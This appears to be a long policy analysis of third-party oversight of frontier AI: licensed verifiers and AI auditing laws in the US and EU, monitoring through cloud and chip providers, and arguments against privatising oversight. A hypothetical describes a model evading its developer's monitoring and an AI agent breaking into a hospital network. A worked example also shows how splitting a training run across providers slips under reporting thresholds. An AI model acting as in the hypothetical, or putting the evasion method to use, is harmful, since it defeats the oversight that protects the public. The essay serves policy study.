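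Orrery, a developer, compares Calder's price and speed with those of other verifiers and hires Calder. Calder's staff read internal records, interview employees and test the newest model. They find that Orrery's monitoring system misses some of the model's attempts to reach outside websites, and they recommend a fix. Calder sends the report to the government and Orrery at the same time, so Orrery cannot hold it back. Orrery has 14 days to explain what it will do, and Calder has another seven to judge whether the plan is enough. Calder approves the plan and issues a certificate, which Orrery shows to its customers.

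Five months later, one of Orrery's AI agents breaks into a hospital's network, and Orrery reports the incident within 72 hours. Calder investigates, concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds, withdraws the certificate, and has seven days to tell the government. If Calder concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to a minister, who can order Orrery to stop using the model. Meanwhile, the hospital sues. The court presumes that Orrery was careful because it held a certificate at the time, but the hospital can still win by proving, for example, that Orrery never made the repair it had promised.

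Officials then review Calder's licence. Calder keeps the licence if it found the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that Orrery failed to make. If Calder missed the weakness because its tests were out of date, officials revoke the licence, and all of Calder's clients must find another verifier or do without a certificate.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action.

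The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside checks of the biggest AI developers. A "large" developer, which has had revenue above $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. A "very large" developer, which has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO's assessment is more demanding than the audit, which a company could pass by following a poor framework.

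Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that it will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Hadfield and Clark wanted public officials to make such value judgements, but the bill leaves much of the judgement to the IVO, which might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to approve each IVO's methods before licensing it and could use that power to limit the IVO's discretion.

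An IVO would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have to publish each report within 30 days, but could redact it where reasonably necessary, for example to protect trade secrets or security. Federal and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. METR had no such appeal when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence in November.

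The IVO could not stop a release, however. A very large developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports. It would not face them for declining to follow the IVO's recommendations, unless the Under Secretary wrote rules requiring corrective action. Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model under the Act, and only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Leaving this power with an official reduces the constitutional doubts about delegating government authority to private bodies.

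The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct. Trahan's summary lists no such protection for developers.

Fathom supports the bill, even though the bill requires the largest companies to be verified and offers them no legal reward. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that legislators can't write perfect rules for a technology that moves this fast, and that competing verifiers can adapt. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill for the same reason. Industry has been less enthusiastic. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier federal proposal for licensed IVOs.

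### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his SB 813 as a voluntary framework for IVOs that takes effect on 1 January. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The bill gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, according to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026).

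SB 813 gives developers little legal benefit for being audited. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts often hear evidence about a defendant's precautions anyway. The provision also applies whatever the audit found, so an audit that found serious faults could help the claimant. A developer that paid for verification would get little of the legal clarity that Fathom promises.

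The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It became law on the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page. A July 2025 version would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors.

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, making Illinois the first state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

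The audit duty in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed the safety framework that the law requires. Illinois sets general requirements for auditors instead of licensing them: the auditor must be competent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes and has to give the state only a redacted copy of the report. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials obtain an IVO's unredacted report on request.

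The FRONTIER Act would also override the Illinois audit requirement, because it would bar states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk. SB 813 may be unaffected, since it imposes no duties on developers. Illinois allows developers to follow a federal standard instead of its own if the federal standard is strict enough.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own testing. The developer appoints the evaluators, and the Code does not create a licence for them. The Code waives the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the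 developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

That last exception matters because qualified evaluators are scarce. The FRONTIER Act instead gives very large developers at least a year to hire an IVO after the government licenses one with room for a client. The Illinois deadline has no such condition, so developers there will need competent auditors in 2028 whether or not enough exist.

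| Measure | Who must be checked | Who chooses the checker | Who licenses it | What a pass confers | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Large developers by an auditor; very large ones also by an IVO | The developer | The Under Secretary licenses IVOs; auditors need no licence | No certificate and no legal protection for developers | In committee in September 2026; audits would start within a year of enactment for existing large developers |
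| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | A developer that opts in | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit, whatever its result | Signed 9 September 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No audit duty for developers reported | No assignment of auditors by the state reported | The state registers auditors | No benefit for developers reported | Signed 9 September 2026; California laws usually take effect the following 1 January |
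| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | Nobody | Evidence of compliance, but no certificate | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | Nobody | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Published July 2025; the Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |

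None of the measures already adopted creates a regulatory market. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but does not license them. California will designate verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because it combines a public standard, competing verifiers with revocable licenses, and a requirement to buy their services, though its IVOs could not impose requirements or fines.

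### Competition on leniency

Developers choose and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law and the EU Code. A developer that wants a quick and easy pass will prefer a lenient verifier, and strict ones may lose business until they lower their standards. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but a disappointed developer can still hire someone else the following year.

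Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might help their clients cheat. Their main answer is licensing, because a regulator that attracts clients through lax oversight risks losing its licence, and with it all its business, when the government measures the results. Competitors would also have a reason to expose cheating, since they lose clients to regulators that get away with it.

This answer works well where failures are frequent enough to count. If cars under one regulator crash twice as often as cars under another, the government will soon know. AI catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier and a strict one could both have clean records for years, and the first clear evidence of leniency might be a disaster. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by using the adequacy of precautions as the test instead of the number of disasters. But adequacy is a matter of expert opinion,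 and a verifier about to lose its licence will probably dispute a finding against it.

The bill's rule on revocation gives verifiers a better reason to be strict. If a model that an IVO has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, the IVO loses its licence unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that stays silent to please a client therefore risks its licence. The rule might encourage verifiers to warn about everything, which would make important warnings harder to find, but that is a smaller problem than silence. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings.

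The small size of the market is harder to fix. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin presents the bill's focus on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models as a strength. That focus will also leave verifiers few clients to compete for. Hadfield and Clark warn that a competitive market is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some of them. A verifier with only two clients has a strong reason not to offend either. And if there are only two verifiers, the government will hesitate to revoke one's licence, because that would leave the other without competition.

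Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. None of these measures would create more clients, although verifiers might find some abroad or among smaller developers. Insurers might have a stronger incentive to be strict, since they would pay for some of the damage.

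### Supervising the verifiers

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators because governments lack the skill to regulate AI directly. But a government has to judge the private regulators, and it may lack the skill for that too. An official who can't judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate will struggle to judge a verifier's tests of them.

Part of their reply is that the government would have fewer organizations to supervise. If 1,000 companies build AI systems in some field, it could watch five or ten verifiers instead. It would also get data and expertise from several competing sources, and companies' fees would cover some of the cost of regulation. This is a good argument for AI in hiring or banking, where there are many companies to watch. It is much weaker for frontier AI, because supervising five verifiers is no easier than supervising five developers, and the government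 might need to understand both.

A stronger reply is that checking someone's work takes fewer people than doing it. An official can ask why a verifier left out a test, have a rival verifier repeat an assessment, or compare two verifiers' findings about similar models, without having to invent the tests. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. The government would still need some experts of its own, and Hadfield and Clark admit that their approach reduces the problem of recruiting them but doesn't remove it.

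Hadfield and Clark also give two examples of failed supervision. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies judged how safe investments were without formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight was badly underfunded, relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that a government must pay for supervision and be ready to punish bad intermediaries. The FRONTIER Act would supply the formal oversight that rating agencies lacked, but it would also give verifiers much of the protection from lawsuits that those agencies had. The threat of losing a licence would therefore have to be verifiers' main incentive to be careful.

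Supervision costs money as well. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), put the state agency's costs under the July 2025 version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year, and that version only required the agency to enroll auditors and take complaints about them. Judging the methods of frontier verifiers would take more expensive staff. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, but Trahan's summary mentions no fee or budget for supervising IVOs. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the criteria for when a modified model needs a new assessment.

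Even a well-funded office can decline to act. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model cannot work if a government is unwilling to regulate the technology industry or fears losing its lead in AI. The Secretary of Commerce, who would appoint the Under Secretary, serves in an administration that has opposed state regulation of AI developers and under a president who praised the White House Accord as "self-policing". The Secretary would also decide whether to suspend a model when an IVO reported an imminent catastrophe.

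## The case for oversight by cloud and chip companies

The company that owns the computers used to train a model can stop the training by switching them off. An evaluator inside Anthropic can criticise a model, and a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could report its faults, but neither could stop its training. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should use the providers' position by making them a first line of detection, much as banks help governments detect money laundering.

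The argument is that hardware is easier to oversee than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. A large data centre is hard to conceal, its owner can turn a customer away, and its meters record how much work it does. Few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, so a regulator that works with those few can oversee every developer who rents from them. The regulator can also identify the customers who matter by the size of their orders and leave everyone else alone. Heim and colleagues consider oversight through cloud companies more precise than restricting chip exports, because a cloud company can end one customer's access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

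### The provider's four jobs

Under the proposal, a provider would protect the systems it hosts, keep records, verify what its largest customers are doing, and enforce rules against them. Providers already guard their buildings and log each customer's usage, which they need for billing.

Record keeping means storing those logs and linking them to a real company so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. Verification takes more effort. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run, and a customer renting 20,000 chips says it is only training several small models. The provider compares this claim with the chips' activity. If the two don't match, the provider asks for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual transfer, and can refer the case to the regulator.

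Heim and colleagues want providers to keep most records to themselves unless they suspect a violation or the government has a legal right to ask for the records. A very large training run, however, might trigger a report automatically.

A provider could enforce the rules by refusing to start a large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government, slowing the work down while the regulator investigates, or closing the account. Closing an account is technically easy, but shutting down one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues is much harder. In 2024, a provider could do that only by looking at the customer's code or data.

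### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading the customer's data.

| Information | What it shows | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, much of it |
| Number of chips rented and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working together, and on what kind of task | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
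| Activity of each chip and its memory | A closer estimate of the work done | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | Which model the customer is training, and on what | The provider normally cannot see these at all |

Training a frontier model produces a distinctive pattern of activity. Tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant load, exchange data with one another in regular ways, and send little to the outside internet. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that companies like theirs often already measure this kind of activity to improve their services.

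Software can learn to recognise these patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, it distinguished between AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of equipment, and nobody was trying to hide anything. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if the results lead to reports to a regulator. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that customers declare what they are doing, that the software check these declarations, and that a person review doubtful cases.

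The measurements also leave out what a regulator would most like to know, such as whether the training data included the genetic sequences of viruses or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might help. It seals off part of the chip so that even the provider cannot look inside, and the sealed part produces a signed statement about the work it has done. A developer could then prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a test. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this for AI oversight.

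### Counting the operations in a training run

Lawmakers use the amount of computing in a training run as a rough sign of how capable and dangerous the resulting model might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

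A provider can estimate the total from its billing records. Take a customer that rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the customer gets 40% of that speed:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is an upper limit on the computing power used to train any single model, since the customer might have trained several small ones or used the chips to answer users' questions. If all of it went to one training run, that run used about six times the EU's threshold.

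If the developer splits the run evenly among seven providers, each one hosts about 2,857 chips and counts 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. A law requiring each provider to report customers who pass the threshold on its own machines would then produce no reports. An honest developer would still declare the run, because the threshold applies to the whole model. But provider reporting is meant to catch developers who don't declare their runs, and they are the ones with a reason to split their work.

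Heim and colleagues suggest that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. This works if the developer uses the seven providers one after another, with all 20,000 chips at each for about 13 days. Each provider's total stays below the threshold, but the rate is high enough to pass it in a little over two weeks. The method works less well if the developer uses all seven at once. Each provider then sees a rate that would take 101 days to reach 10²⁵, so a rule that assumed 90-day training runs would not flag the developer.

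Catching a simultaneous split would require either providers to pool their information, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law, or the government to set a much lower limit on capacity. A US export rule of November 2026 has such a limit, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. H100s are roughly as fast as the chips in this example, so each of the seven providers would be hosting nearly four times the limit, and the developer would need 27 providers to stay under it. However, the rule covers only customers from certain countries, and a limit that low would catch many companies far from the frontier if it applied to everyone.

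Heim and colleagues reply that splitting a training run is harder than it sounds. Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, which is slow between distant sites. Each new generation of models also tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to hide the training of the next generation. Seven providers are enough in the example only because the run is about six times the threshold.

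This is a good answer as long as dangerous abilities require enormous training runs. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, the developer could stay below the threshold without splitting up the work. Heim and colleagues accept that governments would have to keep revising the threshold, and that more efficient training could eventually make computing a poor target for regulation.

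### Guarding the weights

A provider also holds the model weights while a model trains and runs. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets;
3. organised cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders;
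4. routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Only the host can provide some of the necessary protection, such as controlling who enters the building, keeping the chips' built-in software up to date, destroying old drives, and separating one customer's machines from another's. It can also limit how fast data leaves the site. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months. The developer decides which of its employees can access the weights, trains and vets those employees, and secures the software through which users reach the model. Neither can make up for the other's negligence. For example, guarding the building does little to protect the weights if one of the developer's engineers has a copy on a laptop.

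Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful developer together could stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes reaching the highest security level through a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. A developer that rents its computers cannot reach level 5 alone, because the provider controls the facilities and much of the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

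The host's share of the work is likely to grow. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expects developers to stop keeping weights on researchers' own machines and hold them only in data centres. But a host can do little to protect a developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

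### Identity checks and the G42 agreement

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify their foreign customers' identities through programmes like those banks run. According to BIS, the department's export-control bureau, providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could restrict access for customers involved in malicious cyber activity.

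The proposal covered every foreign customer, however small, and critics said it would harm privacy and American sales without stopping many attacks. Heim and colleagues would instead check only customers who rent enough computing power for frontier AI, but they would include American customers, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from a domestic developer.

Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders, issued in January 2021 and October 2023, the second of which Trump later revoked. As of March 2025, the government had not finalized the proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

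Microsoft took on similar responsibilities by agreement. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links to China had worried American officials. G42 would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, to meet standards for the secure and responsible use of AI.

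The agreement supports the case for oversight by providers, because it gave the United States some influence over a foreign company that it could not regulate directly. But Microsoft became G42's investor, its supplier and a guarantor of its good conduct, and the companies announced the deal without publishing the full text. Outsiders could not tell what would count as a breach, or whether Microsoft would act on one if doing so hurt its investment.

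### Rules on where chips are and who uses them

The Commerce Department returned to customer checks in November 2026, this time through export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

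The new rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already installed, so a foreign data centre needs American permission if it later takes on such a customer.

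Suppliers therefore have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns clients that if a data centre won't answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule is close to what Heim and colleagues proposed, but its aim is to keep computing power away from rival countries, and it does nothing about an American developer that trains a dangerous model in the United States.

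It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

A licence does not help if someone moves the chips afterwards, so Congress is considering a requirement to track them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a congested network can delay the reply even from a nearby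 chip.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that inspections or sworn statements would also satisfy the bill, and that it would locate diverted chips without disabling them. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

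Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has begun tracking some of them. It first required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence software if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it said it would require the software at all specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

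Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software also records power use, chip activity and traffic between machines. A cloud provider could use these signals, among others, to recognise a training run. The software cannot switch chips off, so Nvidia could not stop the run, and its leverage comes from its control over future sales.

### Providers with a stake in the outcome

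The companies best placed to monitor developers are often their owners, partners or rivals. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Google also trains frontier models. A provider that reports a violation by a company it has invested in may reduce the value of its investment. A provider that competes with a customer is tempted to collect more information than oversight requires, since the size and timing of a rival's training run are valuable to know.

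Heim and colleagues acknowledge that close partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They propose extra outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection, rules to keep providers independent of their customers and, if necessary, competition law against the closest partnerships. Governments could also license providers and make access to advanced chips depend on honest reporting.

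Most of these remedies give the government work that the scheme was supposed to spare it. The work is fairly easy, however, because an inspector can compare a provider's reports with its electricity use and a register of chip sales without having to judge whether a model is safe.

Nvidia's record shows why someone should make such comparisons. In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also vouched for Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation over suspected smuggling, saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang may be right about the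 count. But Nvidia's assurance is not enough, because it earns money from the customers it inspects.

Some developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres, so the provider and the developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a developer could not avoid them by saying it has no customers, and would add direct inspections by the regulator. That would close the legal gap, but the provider would still not be a third party. The case for oversight by providers is therefore strongest for developers that rent computing power from companies with no stake in them, and much weaker for several frontier developers.

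### Customers who are cut off

A provider that cuts off a customer by mistake can do serious damage. A developer that loses 20,000 chips in the middle of a training run may not find as many elsewhere for months, even if it later proves that it broke no rule. Courts may not restore access in time. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts, Parler went offline and sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia terminated its data-centre contract in April, while the investigations into the company were still open.

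Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may lose access, a clear division of authority between provider and government, and a process for appeal and correction. They also prefer milder steps where possible, such as slowing a suspicious workload until someone investigates it. These safeguards would help, but they do not say who would hear an appeal, how quickly, or whether the chips would keep running in the meantime. They also encourage providers to enforce their own safety rules through their terms of service. A customer would then have no public rule to appeal to, and a private company would decide who may build AI, a power that some scholars call functional sovereignty.

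### Surveillance and customers' trust

Customers, especially foreign ones, may also object to being monitored. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. A European developer might reasonably fear that records collected for AI safety would end up with an intelligence agency or a competitor.

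Their answer is to limit what providers collect and share. The checks would cover only a few companies, rely on usage figures instead of content, and lead to a report only when the provider had reasonable grounds for suspicion. An American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that customer's own government instead of the US government. Confidential computing could eventually prevent a provider from handing over customers' data even under orders, because the provider would be unable to read the data.

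Customers who remain unconvinced could move to a country with less oversight, and the riskiest ones would have the most reason to go. Heim and colleagues therefore think the scheme needs international agreement, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The United States and its allies could also sell advanced chips only to countries that join. Heim and colleagues admit this restriction could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies stay ahead in making chips.

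## The case for keeping oversight in public hands

When a cloud company closes a developer's account for safety reasons, it decides who may build AI. Nobody voted for the company, so even a sensible decision can be troubling. Advocates of public oversight have to explain what is wrong with such decisions and which of an overseer's powers their objection covers.

Critics of private oversight usually object on practical grounds, arguing that private overseers may cut corners or go easy on the clients who pay them. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the law professor Alexander Volokh (2026) replies that a better contract, closer monitoring or a different contractor might fix any fault critics have found so far, and that governments have faults too. Critics therefore need another kind of argument if they think a private company should not fine a developer even when it would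 do so fairly and cheaply.

### Acting in the public's name

*The Case Against Privatization* (Dorfman and Harel, 2012) argues that some acts change their nature when a private body performs them. Its main examples are punishment and war. On this account, a state may imprison someone because imprisonment expresses society's condemnation of a crime. Even if a prison company follows every order the state gives and treats the prisoner exactly as a public prison would, the confinement is still the company's act, so it does not express that condemnation.

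Dorfman and Harel, in *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), turn this into a general theory, in which public institutions act in citizens' name and not just for their benefit. According to Volokh, officials can do so only if they belong to a community that works out together what the public interest requires, and if elected politicians can guide that community and change its rules. A well-meaning contractor cannot meet these conditions alone. Orders always leave gaps, which the contractor must fill with its own judgement, whereas an official draws on a shared practice that is accountable to politicians and, through them, to voters.

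Dorfman and Harel's theory forbids private provision only of "inherently public" goods, whose value depends on the public providing them, and they do not give a full list of these goods. For all other goods, *Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel, 2015) makes the weaker claim that privatization cuts the link between citizens and decisions and so erodes political engagement. A government may decide that the benefits of a contract outweigh this loss.

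### Deciding what people may do

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, in *The Privatized State* (2020), objects to a much wider range of private decisions. Her argument comes from Immanuel Kant. Suppose two neighbours disagree about where the boundary between their land lies. Neither can settle it for the other, however wise or well-meaning, because that would subject one to the other's will. Only a decision made in everyone's name can bind them both, and for Cordelli that requires a democratic state. If the state then lets private bodies decide what people are entitled to, citizens are again subject to someone else's private judgement.

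Contractors deliver services, but they also make decisions that affect people's liberty, as Icardi (2024) points out in a commentary on Cordelli's book *The Privatized State*. Cordelli's example is WorkOpts, a company that ran welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for at least 10% of them, while its parent company demanded a profit of 8%. Managers met the contractual targets but drastically cut the time caseworkers spent with each person. According to Cordelli, the managers were not acting in the government's name, because they made decisions about welfare for the sake of profit, which an official in the same job would have no right to consider.

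The objection also applies to non-profits. A non-profit has no shareholders, but it has its own mission, which the public may not share. Cordelli, and Dorfman and Harel, apply their arguments to charities as well as companies.

### Which powers the arguments cover

Neither theory was written for AI evaluators. Applied to the five steps of power, from advising to compelling, they give different answers.

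| Step | Must officials perform it for it to be the public's own act? | Does it settle anyone's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | No | No |
| Publish | No; the evaluator speaks in its own name | No; a report can hurt a company's reputation but imposes no duty |
| Certify | Probably not | Yes, if the certificate changes someone's legal position |
| Block | Perhaps, if the body is enforcing a public rule | Yes, if the body is using power the state gave it |
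| Compel | Yes, at least for fines and other punishments | Yes |

METR's work at Anthropic falls in the first two rows. METR publishes its own opinion of the company's risks, and readers value that opinion partly because no government was involved. Even the weaker worry about political engagement hardly applies here. The legal review site Jotwell defines privatization as the transfer to private bodies of functions that the state typically supplies, but the state had no such function to transfer, since METR's staff were testing GPT-4 before the UK founded its institute in November 2023.

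Certification is a harder case. In the earlier example, an AI agent belonging to a client of Calder, the imaginary verifier, broke into a hospital's network. Calder's certificate made the hospital's lawsuit harder to win, even though the hospital never hired Calder. Cordelli's objection applies to that certificate. It hardly applies to an audit under California's SB 813, which a court may consider as evidence but does not have to follow.

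The FRONTIER Act raises the same problem, because it would let verifiers help judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Engineers can estimate the risks, but how much risk the public should accept is a political decision. Cordelli has good reason to object if a verifier that wants to keep its client makes that decision.

The cloud company shows a gap in both theories, which address only public power in private hands. Dorfman and Harel's argument doesn't cover an owner deciding who may enter their land, because the owner doesn't claim to act for everyone. By the same reasoning, a provider that closes an account under its own terms of service is using an ordinary private right. If the government orders the provider to enforce a public safety rule, the objections to delegation apply, even though the customer now has a public rule to appeal to and is probably better off. Limiting private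 power that never came from the state would require a different remedy, such as a law restricting the grounds on which a provider may refuse service.

### Writing public duties into contracts

Volokh mainly replies that a contract can supply most of what private bodies are said to lack. For example, the government can answer the objection that politicians can't redirect a contractor by demanding the right to intervene and to cancel without paying damages. Dorfman and Harel accept that employees of a company that truly deferred to officials could count as public officials, but they call the case "fantastic" because the company would have to abandon its own purposes. Volokh answers that companies routinely accept demanding terms when they are paid enough.

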